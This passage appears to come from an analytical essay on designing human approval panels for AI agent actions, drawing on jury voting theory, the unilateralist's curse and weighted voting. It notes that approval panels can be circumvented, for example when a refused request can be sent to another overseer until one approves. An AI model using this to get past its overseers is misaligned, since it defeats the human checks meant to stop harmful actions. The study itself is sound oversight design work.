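If a panel grows, the number of approvals it requires should grow too, but by less than the number of new members. Sah and Stiglitz derive this result and compare it with the "marginal majority rule", which adds one required approval for every two new members. That rule is right if members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one. If they are more likely to approve a bad one, the number of required approvals should rise faster than the rule prescribes. This comparison holds whatever the stakes and however common bad projects are.

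For the composite overseers, the quota should rise by about 13 for every 14 people added. This is close to giving everyone a veto, but the small difference matters in a large panel. With sixteen overseers and *H* between about 24 and 124, the best quota is 15, so a single mistaken overseer can't block a safe action. This panel blocks 8.2% of safe actions, slightly fewer than a panel of three with a veto each, and catches 66% of harmful ones, compared with 35.5% for the panel of three. Giving all sixteen a veto would catch more harmful actions but block more than four times as many safe ones.

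As a panel grows without limit, both errors vanish if the required share of approvals lies between *b* and *a*. By the law of large numbers, the share of overseers who approve approaches *a* for safe actions and *b* for harmful ones, so a required share between the two separates safe actions from harmful ones. For the composite overseers, it has to lie between 86.4% and 97%. A huge panel would release practically every harmful action under a majority requirement, which is far below that range, and would block practically everything under unanimity, which is above it.

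This is an elegant way to use poor judges, but it has little practical use here. To bring both errors down to 1%, the panel would need well over a hundred composite overseers. They would also have to err independently, which becomes less plausible as more of them read the same prompt. Even on small panels, though, the right share of approvals to require depends on how often these particular people approve, and there is no special reason to set it at one half.

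### When one approval is enough

The lowest requirement is one approval, which lets any overseer allow the action alone. An organisation may end up with this rule without choosing it. If the agent sends its request to whichever overseer is free, and can send it to another after a refusal, then one approval is enough in practice, even if each overseer believes she can stop the action.

Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analyse this arrangement for two firms that screen the same projects. A project that one firm rejects goes to the other, so it fails only if both reject it. They compare this with two bureaus that must both approve a project. The two firms accept more good projects and more bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, the firms' arrangement is more profitable when the screeners are strict, meaning that their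 approval rates for good and bad projects, *a* and *b*, add up to less than 1. Two composite overseers are lenient, with *a* + *b* = 1.83. If 1% of requests are harmful, requiring both overseers to approve is better than requiring only one once a harmful action does more than about 25 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

Moral philosophers call the danger of letting one person decide for everybody the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member can launch an initiative that affects all of them. Every member wants the common good and estimates the initiative's value with an independent random error. If the initiative is harmful, and each of *N* people has a chance *b* of mistaking it for beneficial, somebody launches it with probability 1 − (1 − *b*)ᴺ, which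 is the quota formula with *k* = 1.

So the person who most overestimates the initiative makes the decision, much as the bidder who overvalues an item tends to win the auction. In one of the paper's numerical cases, where the harm is as large as the typical error of estimation, a single person would go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, when many others could have done the same but had not. He thought that a few rabbits could do little harm.

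The unilateralist's curse raises the error rate most in groups whose members are individually reliable. Each composite overseer alone approves 86% of harmful actions, so making one approval sufficient can add at most 14 percentage points, bringing the rate to nearly 100%. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, imagines ten organisations that each misjudge a hard case 10% of the time, which gives a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead with a harmful plan. The essay also considers plans that need two organisations. For these, the quota formula gives a 26% chance of a harmful launch at the same error rate. Requiring a majority of six would reduce the chance to less than one in 5,000.

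Bostrom and colleagues count the opposite problem as part of the same curse. Where every member can block an initiative, a good one fails if a single person underestimates it. If ten overseers each had a veto and each wrongly refused 10% of safe actions, together they would block 65% of safe actions. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, although they allow that some of those vetoes presumably reflect differing national interests.

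Their remedies include sharing information before anyone acts, setting a higher personal bar for acting alone, and holding a majority vote. In their model with five people, a majority vote does almost as well as somebody who knows the true value. But each person in that model is as likely to overestimate the value as to underestimate it, and so is right more often than not. The composite overseers are wrong about most harmful actions, so a majority vote would help them very little.

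One of several replies to the curse is that *k* = 1 is less bad than the formula suggests because sensible people would hold back. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that a rational person knows her decision matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' restraint is evidence against acting. This result depends on the kind of strategic reasoning that can also change how people use a veto. Even if people reason this way, the group makes far more mistakes than it would by majority vote, so the reply weakens the curse but gives no reason to choose *k* = 1.

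People seem to hold back too little. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants often went ahead if the expected result looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. They were also reluctant to be solely responsible for a bad outcome. This reluctance was usually too weak to stop them, but it did reduce excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Both conditions hold for a small panel that approves dangerous commands, provided the overseers realise the command is dangerous.

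A broader objection is that people acting alone have done a great deal of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people such as Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, and argues that loyalty, conformity and punishment already discourage unilateral action more than enough. Bostrom and colleagues anticipated this objection. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember, and that even if the curse is real, it could have offset excessive deference in the past.

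The list of heroes is weaker evidence than it seems when applied to a panel of overseers. Tubman's opponents did not share her goals, whereas the unilateralist's curse concerns people who want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. Petrov, a Soviet officer, is famous for treating a warning of American missiles in 1983 as a false alarm. He is an example of one person stopping something, so his case supports a veto, if it supports any rule.

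*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) is the most useful reply for someone designing an approval process. Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often limit the damage. For example, he argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because the later stages of testing exist to find such problems. He thinks caution matters most where no such stages exist, as with rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI involves all three.

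By that reasoning, one approval is enough for an agent's change to a test copy of the bookings database, since somebody will inspect the copy before it replaces the original. One approval may also be enough for deleting the 40,000 rows from the live database if the company has a recent backup and has checked that it can restore it. Without such a backup, nothing after the approval would correct a mistake, so one approval is not enough, because it lets the most optimistic of the three overseers decide.

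## Veto power and how it changes the way people vote

If overseers vote the same way under every rule, a panel of fixed size approves the fewest harmful actions when every overseer has a veto. But the rule may affect how they vote. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that a unanimity requirement gives doubtful voters a reason to vote yes. As a result, a jury that must be unanimous may convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority.

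A criminal jury has the same structure as a panel of overseers. It acquits unless enough jurors vote to convict, just as the software blocks an agent's action unless enough overseers approve it. A vote to convict therefore corresponds to a vote to approve. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to a false approval, and acquitting a guilty one corresponds to a false refusal.

### Voting as if everyone else had approved

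A single vote often doesn't change the outcome. Suppose each of the booking company's three overseers can veto the deletion of the 40,000 rows. If the database engineer refuses, the rows stay, however the head of customer support votes. Her vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome, only if both her colleagues approve. She may not know how they will vote, but she can ignore the cases where her vote has no effect, so she should vote as if both had approved.

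If her colleagues examined the rows separately and voted honestly, their approvals are also evidence. Suppose each overseer judges both safe and harmful actions correctly 70% of the time, safe and harmful requests are equally common, and approving a harmful action is as bad as refusing a safe one. If the head of support has doubts and decides alone, the deletion is harmful with probability 70%, and she should refuse. But her vote is pivotal only if both colleagues approve, which makes two favourable judgments and one unfavourable one. That combination has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 for a safe action and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 for a harmful one. The deletion is then safe with probability 70%, so she should approve it despite her doubts.

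This reasoning requires the overseers to want the same thing, because she learns little from the engineer's approval if he would approve anything to close the ticket. They also have to vote without discussing the request first, or she would already know what they think. And she has to work all this out, which few people do unprompted.

### The result with judgments that are right 70% of the time

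If every doubtful overseer approved, all requests would pass and an approval would no longer be evidence of anything. A doubtful overseer should then go back to refusing. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only her own vote. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's equilibrium, overseers with a favourable impression always approve, and those with doubts approve with some probability σ. With judgments that are right 70% of the time, each overseer approves a safe action with probability 0.7 + 0.3σ and a harmful one with probability 0.3 + 0.7σ. A doubtful overseer is indifferent between her two votes when her colleagues' approvals exactly offset her own doubt:

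((0.7 + 0.3σ) / (0.3 + 0.7σ))ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7 / 0.3.

Solving this gives σ = 0.31 for three overseers and σ = 0.65 for six. The panel's error rates follow from raising the individual approval rates to the power *n*. In the table, "strategic" votes are the equilibrium votes, and "honest" votes follow each overseer's own impression.

| Panel and rule | Harmful actions approved | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
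| Three, veto rule, honest votes | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Three, veto rule, strategic votes | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| Three, majority rule | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Six, veto rule, honest votes | 0.1% | 88.2% |
| Six, veto rule, strategic votes | 18.6% | 48.5% |
| Six, majority rule (four approvals) | 7.0% | 25.6% |

Honest voting is an equilibrium for the majority panels, so they need only one row each. With three overseers, strategic voting makes false approvals about five times as common under the veto rule, but they are still rarer than under majority rule. Six overseers approve more than twice as many harmful actions under the veto rule as under majority rule, and they also block more safe ones. The famous conclusion that unanimous juries convict more innocent people therefore does not apply to the smallest panels, which organisations are most likely to use.

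By voting strategically, the overseers in this model partly correct a veto rule that is too strict when both errors are equally bad. This lowers the average of the two error rates from 34% to 32% for three overseers and from 44% to 34% for six.

Adding more overseers does not help. As the panel grows, each doubtful overseer becomes more willing to approve, and the veto rule's false approval rate rises towards 23% while its false refusal rate stays near one half. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, prove a version of this for evidence that comes in degrees rather than as a yes or no. In their model, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the jury grows under every rule that requires a fixed share of votes, except unanimity.

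With graded evidence, overseers no longer need to randomise. Each approves if her impression of danger is below a threshold, as in signal detection theory, and the veto rule leads her to raise that threshold. Suppose six overseers have normally distributed impressions with a sensitivity (*d*′) of 1.05. With an honest threshold of 0.52, each would be right 70% of the time. Under the veto rule, the equilibrium threshold is 1.71. The panel then approves 17% of harmful actions, about as many as in the simpler model, but blocks only 23% of safe ones, compared with 48% in that model. Much of the veto rule's apparent tendency to block safe actions therefore comes from the simpler model's treating slight and serious doubts alike.

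### When a doubtful overseer should refuse

Most requests that need human approval don't have equal stakes, and the argument weakens when approving a harmful action does more harm than blocking a good one. Sah and Stiglitz find the best quota using the likelihood ratio *L*(*k*), which also shows how much the argument weakens.

Under the veto rule, a doubtful overseer's vote matters only if the other *n* − 1 overseers approve. If they vote honestly, the panel's evidence is then *n* − 1 favourable judgments and one unfavourable one, with a combined strength of *L*(*n* − 1). She should approve only if that number is at least β, which combines the stakes with the share of requests that are harmful. The veto rule is the best quota for honest voters only if *L*(*n* − 1) is below β, so a doubtful overseer has an incentive to approve against her own judgment only where the organisation has set the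 quota too high.

In the example with three overseers who are right 70% of the time, *L*(2) is 2.33 and β is 1, so the veto rule is too strict and doubtful overseers have a reason to soften it. If harm were common or serious enough to raise β above 2.33, they would have no such reason.

For the composite overseers, who approve 97% of safe actions and 86.4% of harmful ones, much less potential harm is enough to justify refusing. Their approvals are such weak evidence that two approvals do little to offset a colleague's doubt. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a doubtful member of a panel of three should refuse once the harm is more than about 28 times the benefit. For the deletion, which is worth $1,000, she should refuse if a mistake would cost $50,000, but she has a reason to approve if it would cost only $20,000. At $50,000, honest refusal remains her best vote in panels of up to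 eight. In a panel of nine, the other eight members' approvals would outweigh her doubt.

This holds only if the overseers weigh the errors the same way the organisation does. An engineer who thinks a lost reservation hardly matters will find a reason to approve, even if the company has chosen the veto rule well.

### Doubtful voters in the laboratory

Economists have tested the theory in experiments with two jars of coloured balls. The experimenters secretly choose one jar, each participant sees a ball drawn from it, and the group votes on which jar was chosen. Because the experimenters know how informative each ball is, they can tell when somebody votes against her own evidence.

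*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) compared groups of three and six people under majority and unanimity rules, with and without a straw poll before the vote. Under unanimity, between 30% and 50% of participants whose evidence pointed to innocence voted to convict. This supports the idea that people vote differently when any one of them can block the result. Yet groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the prediction.

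The two findings are consistent because many participants voted strategically to convict, but too few did so to make unanimity produce more false convictions than majority rule. In a group of six where balls are right 70% of the time, the equilibrium has 65% of doubtful jurors voting to convict. If the share is *x*, a group that needs unanimity convicts an innocent defendant with probability (0.3 + 0.7*x*)⁶. This is lower than the 7.0% of an honest majority when *x* is less than about 49%. At 40%, for example, it is 3.8%. In groups of three, unanimity produces fewer false convictions even at the equilibrium.

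Random mistakes widen the gap. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction, while under majority rule mistakes can also add up to a conviction. If six jurors in the equilibrium each cast the wrong vote 5% of the time, the false conviction rate under unanimity falls from 18.6% to 15.2%. The same error rate raises false convictions under majority rule with honest voting from 7.0% to 8.7%. Guarnaschelli and colleagues accounted for both the individual votes and the group results with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually, but not always, choose the better option and expect others to do the same.

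*An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern, more strongly, in larger groups, of twelve people each. Each participant's evidence was a ball that indicated the correct verdict 75% of the time, and payments made a false conviction twice as costly as a false acquittal. When everyone voted at once and conviction required a unanimous vote, only 19% of participants with innocent evidence voted to convict, whereas the equilibrium prediction was 72%. About a fifth of those with guilty evidence voted to acquit. All 60 verdicts were acquittals, although the defendant was guilty in 21 cases. When conviction required only ten of the twelve votes, groups convicted twice in 60 verdicts, both times correctly, and acquitted 30 guilty defendants.

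In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) tested 864 participants in groups of nine. Under unanimity, 53% of those with unfavourable evidence voted to approve, below the equilibrium rate of 77%. Individual voters differed, with 31% always refusing on unfavourable evidence and 41% never doing so. Groups almost never approved when most of the evidence was unfavourable, but they also approved only about 4% of the time when five of the nine pieces of evidence favoured approval.

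These experiments support the intuition that vetoes are safest, if "safest" means the fewest false approvals. Strategic voting removed some of that protection, and vetoes still blocked some safe actions. But participants, unlike real overseers, knew exactly how reliable their evidence was. Those in the study by Bouton and colleagues also played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the group had been right. An overseer of an AI agent may wait months for comparable feedback, so she has less chance to learn whether to trust her colleagues' approvals.

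### When a refusal is not final

Coughlan (2000, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*) replied that Feddersen and Pesendorfer had left out mistrials and discussion, both features of real juries. When either is included, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then avoids errors better than any alternative rule.

Mistrials matter because a jury that must be unanimous to convict usually must be unanimous to acquit too. One juror's vote can therefore decide the outcome in two situations. If everyone else votes to convict, her refusal causes a mistrial, and the defendant may be tried again. If everyone else votes to acquit, her vote to convict also causes a mistrial. A doubtful juror who considers only the first situation has a reason to convict. The second gives her a reason to vote honestly, since an acquittal supported by both her own evidence and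 everyone else's votes is probably right.

If an agent can resubmit a refused request, a refusal loses less, even without a formal mistrial. In the earlier example, three overseers are each right 70% of the time, one request in a hundred is harmful, and $20,000 is at stake. If a refusal loses the whole $1,000 benefit of the deletion, β is only 0.2, and a doubtful overseer has a strong reason to approve. If the agent can resubmit the request tomorrow and the delay costs $50, β rises to 4, which is above 2.33, so she should refuse. An organisation can therefore encourage honest refusals by making it easy for the agent to resubmit requests with better evidence.

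An oversight system could also copy the jury more closely by running an action that all overseers approve, blocking one that all refuse, and escalating the rest. A single refusal would then trigger further review instead of blocking the action. Whether this helps depends on whether the next reviewer is better informed and how long people can wait.

Coughlan's point about discussion is that if overseers share what they have seen before voting, the head of support no longer has to infer her colleagues' opinions from an imagined tie. Duggan and Martinelli note that one non-binding straw vote is enough to share evidence when each person's evidence is a plain yes or no, but that graded evidence is harder to convey. The overseers also need to share a goal. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, describe Coughlan's result that full sharing fails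 in the standard model when members might still disagree afterwards, and they construct a different model in which it can succeed.

In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen describes the theory as an abstract model of people's incentives, not of how they reason, and notes that it leaves out deliberation. He did not offer it as a case for abolishing unanimous verdicts.

### A ballot with a third option

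Under the veto rule, an overseer with a slight doubt must either refuse, which blocks the action on weak evidence, or approve, which hides her doubt from the panel. Members of the United Nations Security Council argued over this problem in the Council's early years because they could not dissent without vetoing.

Under majority voting with veto power, an overseer with a slight doubt can dissent without blocking the action on their own, and save the veto for strong evidence of danger.

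An invented example shows the benefit. Suppose a safe action looks fine to each of three overseers 70% of the time, raises a slight doubt 29% of the time and looks clearly dangerous 1% of the time. For a harmful action, the figures are 30%, 50% and 20%. Every overseer refuses or vetoes an action that looks clearly dangerous, so they only need to decide how to vote when they have a slight doubt.

| Rule and response to a slight doubt | Harmful actions approved | Safe actions blocked |
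|---|---|---|
| Veto rule, refuse | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Veto rule, approve | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Majority rule, refuse | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Majority with veto power, dissent | 16.2% | 23.1% |

If both kinds of action are equally common and both errors are equally bad, majority with veto power makes the fewest mistakes, at 19.6%. Under the veto rule, overseers do best by approving most of the actions they slightly doubt and refusing the rest, but they are still wrong 26.7% of the time. An organisation that cares almost exclusively about false approvals would still choose the first row, but it would lose two-thirds of the agent's useful actions.

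Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue that majority with veto power is better for everyone than the usual unanimous rules. Suppose the voters share a goal. Under majority with veto power, they can reproduce the veto rule by never using the dissent option, or majority rule by never using the veto. Their best pattern of votes is therefore at least as good as the best under either of those rules. It is also an equilibrium, because no voter can gain by departing from it when all want the same result.

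The proof compares the best equilibria, but the larger ballot can also have a bad one. If everyone expects the others to use only approvals and vetoes, a single dissent has no effect on the outcome, so nobody has a reason to start dissenting. The panel then behaves as it would under the veto rule. Experiments are needed to find out whether people reach the better equilibrium.

### The three-way ballot in the laboratory

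Bouton and colleagues tested it in two settings with groups of nine. In one, favourable and unfavourable balls were equally informative, each right 70% of the time. In the other, an unfavourable ball was rare but strong evidence. It appeared in 30% of the cases the group should refuse and only 1% of those it should approve, so one was enough to justify refusing even if the other eight balls were favourable. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the second half of the sessions, once participants had had time to learn.

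| Rule | Equally informative evidence | Strong evidence for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Majority with veto power | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Veto rule | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority rule | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Majority with veto power, options relabelled | 36.3% | 15.7% |

With equally informative evidence, majority with veto power produced a third as many mistakes as the veto rule and about as many as majority rule. Nearly all the improvement over the veto rule came from fewer false refusals, because the veto rule already produced very few false approvals. Even when their ball was unfavourable, participants chose the veto only 2.3% of the time.

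When the evidence for refusal was strong, the veto rule led to slightly fewer mistakes, but the difference could be due to chance. Both rules did far better than majority rule, under which eight people with weak favourable evidence can outvote one person with decisive evidence against. Under majority with veto power, 12% of participants who held an unfavourable ball voted against without using their veto, although a veto was clearly the better choice. Bouton and colleagues tentatively suggest that some people are reluctant to settle the outcome for the whole group. That reluctance would be dangerous on an approval panel, because the action could go ahead even though one overseer had good evidence against it.

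The composite overseers are closer to the setting with strong refusal evidence, because their refusals are much stronger evidence than their approvals. For overseers like these, a dissent option may add little to the veto rule. But the prompts they answered gave them no way to register a slight doubt, so they may have approved some actions despite having one. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

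### What to call the veto

The last row of the table uses the same rule with different names for the voting options. In the original version, participants could vote "blue" to approve, "red" to dissent, or "veto blue". In the relabelled version, a vote for "red" was the veto, and participants who wanted only to dissent had to abstain. In a purely strategic model, the names should make no difference.

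When the evidence was equally informative, the relabelling raised mistakes from 12.7% to 36.3%, about as many as under the veto rule. Participants with an unfavourable ball now vetoed 28% of the time instead of 2%, and those with a favourable ball did so 5% of the time. At these rates, if the members of a group of nine acted independently, at least one would veto about 68% of the cases that deserved approval, compared with 9% under the original labels. When there was strong evidence for refusal, the relabelling made no significant difference, since most people with an unfavourable ball should have vetoed anyway.

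Bouton and colleagues found that part of this behaviour comes from people with unfavourable evidence choosing the option with the matching name, without working out what it does. This doesn't explain all of the behaviour, because few participants followed the labels consistently. For designing an approval screen, the direction of the effect matters more than its cause. If the three buttons read "approve", "abstain" and "reject", and "reject" is a veto, overseers with slight doubts will probably block many safe actions. Labelling the buttons "approve", "object" and "block" would make the difference between an objection and a veto clearer.

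Overseers can also use the veto too rarely. If they have to get past a warning and write a justification first, an overseer who has seen a dangerous command may only object, and her two colleagues can then outvote her. An organisation has to choose which error its screen design makes more likely. For an action like deleting a live database without a backup, it should make the veto easy to use.

### Which assumptions fit overseers of AI agents

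The theory of strategic voting applies best when a few competent people examine a request separately, want the same outcome and vote once without seeing each other's answers. An approval system that sends the same prompt to three experts could meet most of these conditions. The theory also assumes that a refusal is final, which is usually false because the agent can ask again. And it assumes that colleagues' approvals are strong evidence, which is false when those colleagues approve 86% of dangerous commands. An overseer who reasons well would not let such approvals override her doubts about a high-stakes action.

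The overseers may also not share a common goal. The security officer, who answers for breaches but not for delays, has a private reason to refuse, and giving her the option to dissent won't remove it. Bouton and colleagues show that, if everyone votes strategically, majority with veto power still ranks above the veto rule when some members have private reasons to prefer the status quo, because those members can block the proposal under either rule. If the company regards her refusals as a problem, it has to change what she answers for or take away her veto.

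An overseer may also become more lenient under the veto rule because she reads the request less carefully, expecting the two colleagues who can also stop the action to catch whatever she misses. She relies on somebody else refusing, whereas strategic voters assume that everyone else has approved. Both approve more harmful actions, but only the strategic voters make good use of the evidence.

The veto rule can still let through fewer harmful actions than majority voting despite a good deal of this leniency. Three overseers with the error rates of Yan's participants, voting independently, would approve 36% of harmful actions by majority and 7% under the veto rule. The veto rule would lose its advantage only if it led each of them to approve 71% of harmful actions instead of 40%. For the composite overseers, the figure would have to rise from 86% to 98%, which is higher than the 95% that Anthropic's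 testers reached after fifty prompts. Strategic voting is therefore a weak argument against vetoes on a panel of three. Stronger arguments are that vetoes block safe actions and that each refusal takes time to resolve.

No experiment has measured how overseers of AI agents change their votes when they gain or lose a veto. An organisation could find out by planting harmless test requests, half under a veto rule and half under majority rule, and comparing each person's votes. It would have to tell the overseers which rule applied to each request.

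## Giving some overseers more weight than others

Under a quota, an approval from the database engineer counts the same as one from the head of customer support. If he recognises bad database commands much more often than she does, the panel wastes some of his knowledge. A weighted rule can give his vote more influence, and if the overseers judge independently, probability theory determines how much more.

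### The log-odds rule

In the simplest case, safe and harmful requests are equally common, both errors are equally bad, and each overseer is right about either kind of action with the same probability *p*. Suppose the first of three overseers approves and the other two refuse. That happens with probability *p*₁(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃) if the action is safe and (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂*p*₃ if it is harmful. The panel should release the action if the first number is larger, which means that

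*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) > *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) × *p*₃/(1 − *p*₃).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each overseer therefore gets a weight equal to the log-odds of being right,

*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

and the panel follows the side with more total weight. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed that no other rule is right more often. An overseer who guesses has a weight of 0. One with an accuracy of 0.6 has 0.41 and one with 0.9 has 2.20, enough to outvote five people at 0.6.

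| Accuracies | Weights | Best member alone | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.20, 0.41, 0.41 | 90% | 79.2% |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.39, 0.85, 0.85 | 80% | 82.6% |

In the first panel, the expert outweighs both colleagues together, so he should decide alone. In the second he does not, and the majority is right more often than he is. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, prove that a panel of any size should defer to its best member if that member's weight exceeds the sum of all the others, and not otherwise. With three overseers who all beat chance, the only alternative is a majority vote, so the exact weights matter only for choosing between these two rules.

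Larger panels allow rules between following one expert and taking a simple majority. Shapley and Grofman consider five people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. One of the two experts alone is right 90% of the time, and a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time. The weighted rule is right 92.7% of the time, because the two experts decide when they agree and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

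An overseer's weight depends only on her own accuracy, so a company can assign it once and keep it when the on-call rota changes. But her influence also depends on who else is on the panel. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three members have accuracies of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, and the third should decide alone. If the first member's accuracy rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes a majority vote, although the other two members' weights are unchanged.

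### Separate weights for approvals and refusals

Overseers of AI agents are rarely as good at recognising harmful actions as safe ones, so one accuracy figure is not enough to weight their votes. The composite overseer approves 97% of safe actions and 86.4% of harmful ones. If one request in a hundred is harmful, she judges 96% of requests correctly, and the simple formula would give her a weight of 3.2 whichever way she votes. That far overstates how strong her approval is as evidence that an action is safe.

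The same comparison of probabilities gives the correct values. An approval is worth ln(*a*/*b*) and a refusal is worth ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)), which is negative. The action should run if these values sum to at least ln β, where β combines the stakes with the share of harmful requests, as it did for quotas. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the general result. Engineers who combine yes-or-no readings from sensors call it the Chair–Varshney rule. According to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), the readings must be independent given the true state, and their error probabilities must be known.

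For the composite overseer, an approval is worth 0.12 and a refusal −1.51, so one refusal outweighs thirteen approvals. If β is 1, any member of a panel of up to fourteen can block an action alone, although nobody has a formal veto. This power depends on the stakes. If one request in a hundred is harmful and a mistake does only twenty times as much harm as a safe action does good, one member's refusal does not block the action even if nobody approves it.

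Panels with unequal members are where weighting matters most. Suppose the engineer approves 95% of safe deletions and 20% of harmful ones, while his two colleagues are composite overseers. His approval is worth 1.56 and his refusal −2.77. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the best rule again depends on the ratio of harm to benefit:

- From about 8 to 23, the engineer should decide alone.
- From 23 to 117, he and at least one colleague should have to approve.
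- From 117 to 593, all three should have to approve.

The middle rule is the one in which his vote counts for two, each colleague's counts for one, and releasing the action takes three.

Good weights also remove the incentive to vote strategically. In *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) prove that if overseers share a goal and their votes are combined by the best weighted rule, no overseer can improve the result by voting against her own judgment. If one could, a rule that made the same change to her vote would do better, so the original rule would not have been the best.

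When members differ in accuracy, the best unweighted quota does not guarantee that each member helps most by voting for the answer they think is right. In one of Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's examples, a committee has one member who is always right and one who is almost always right, and ties go to the more likely answer. The second member helps most by always voting for the less likely answer, because the first member's vote then decides the outcome.

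### Estimating the weights

An organisation has to estimate *a* and *b* for each overseer. It can use past outcomes, planted test requests, or the pattern of agreement between overseers.

Past outcomes alone are misleading, because people usually discover that an action is harmful only if it runs. Under the veto rule, every harmful action that ran had everyone's approval. The record of known failures would therefore show a catch rate of zero for each overseer, even those who had stopped many other harmful actions. To correct this, somebody also has to investigate a sample of the refused requests.

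Planted requests avoid the problem, since the organisation knows the right answer and can show the same tests to everyone. But they take up overseers' time and make harmful requests seem more common than they are. An overseer who sees a test every hour may judge requests more suspiciously than she would in ordinary work.

The third method needs no right answers at all. Suppose three overseers judge independently with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 on both kinds of action. The first agrees with each colleague on 58% of requests, and the colleagues agree with each other on 52%. For any pair, twice the agreement rate minus one equals (2*p*ᵢ − 1)(2*p*ⱼ − 1). The three agreement rates therefore give

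(2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64,

so *p*₁ = 0.9, assuming that all three do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene published a more general version in 1979. It starts with a guess at each person's error rates and uses the votes to calculate how likely each answer is for each case. It then re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to two language models that classified code comments, and uses 400 human-labelled examples to set the starting values. *AGORA* (2026) is a method for combining language-model judges when the evaluation set is small.

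Weights based on agreement are unreliable because small errors can change them a lot. If chance lowered the 52% in the example to 51%, the same calculation would put the first overseer's accuracy above 100%, and an error of that size is normal even with 1,000 requests. Shared errors also raise the accuracy estimates, so two overseers who copy each other look like experts until somebody corrects for their dependence.

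### Why rare harm makes the estimates poor

An organisation can measure an overseer's catch rate only on harmful requests. If one request in a hundred is harmful, 1,000 requests include about ten harmful ones. A composite overseer has a 23% chance of missing all ten, in which case her estimated *b* is 1. The formula then divides by zero, and her next refusal counts as infinitely strong evidence that the action is safe.

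Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse this problem for the simple case where each person has one accuracy. Someone who answers all ten test questions correctly gets an infinite weight and can never be outvoted. Their Bayesian remedy adds a few imaginary results to the record before calculating the odds. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a perfect score on ten questions gives a weight of ln 11, or 2.40.

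They also simulated panels of five whose accuracies varied evenly between 0 and 1. The Bayesian weights did best at every sample size. Plain log-odds weights needed about 60 test questions per person to overtake a cruder formula, *p* − ½, which never gives extreme weights. In another simulation, with accuracies fixed so that the two formulas differed as much as possible, log-odds weights needed only about 13. If one request in a hundred is harmful, an overseer would have to see about 6,000 requests to meet 60 harmful ones, so planted tests are the only practical source of that many for most organisations.

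### What wrong weights cost

Overrating a good overseer usually does little damage. If the company thinks the best member of the 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 panel has an accuracy of 0.9, it will let him decide alone and lose 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. Trusting the wrong person is worse. In the 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 panel, letting one of the weaker members decide gives an accuracy of 60%, compared with 79.2% for equal votes.

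The next table shows the same comparison for the engineer and his two composite colleagues. One request in a hundred is harmful, and a harmful action does fifty times as much harm as a safe action does good. The last column gives the net gain from 100 requests, where one unit is the value of one safe action.

| Rule | Harmful actions approved | Safe actions blocked | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer and at least one colleague | 19.6% | 5.1% | 84.2 |
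| Engineer alone | 20.0% | 5.0% | 84.1 |
| Veto rule | 14.9% | 10.6% | 81.0 |
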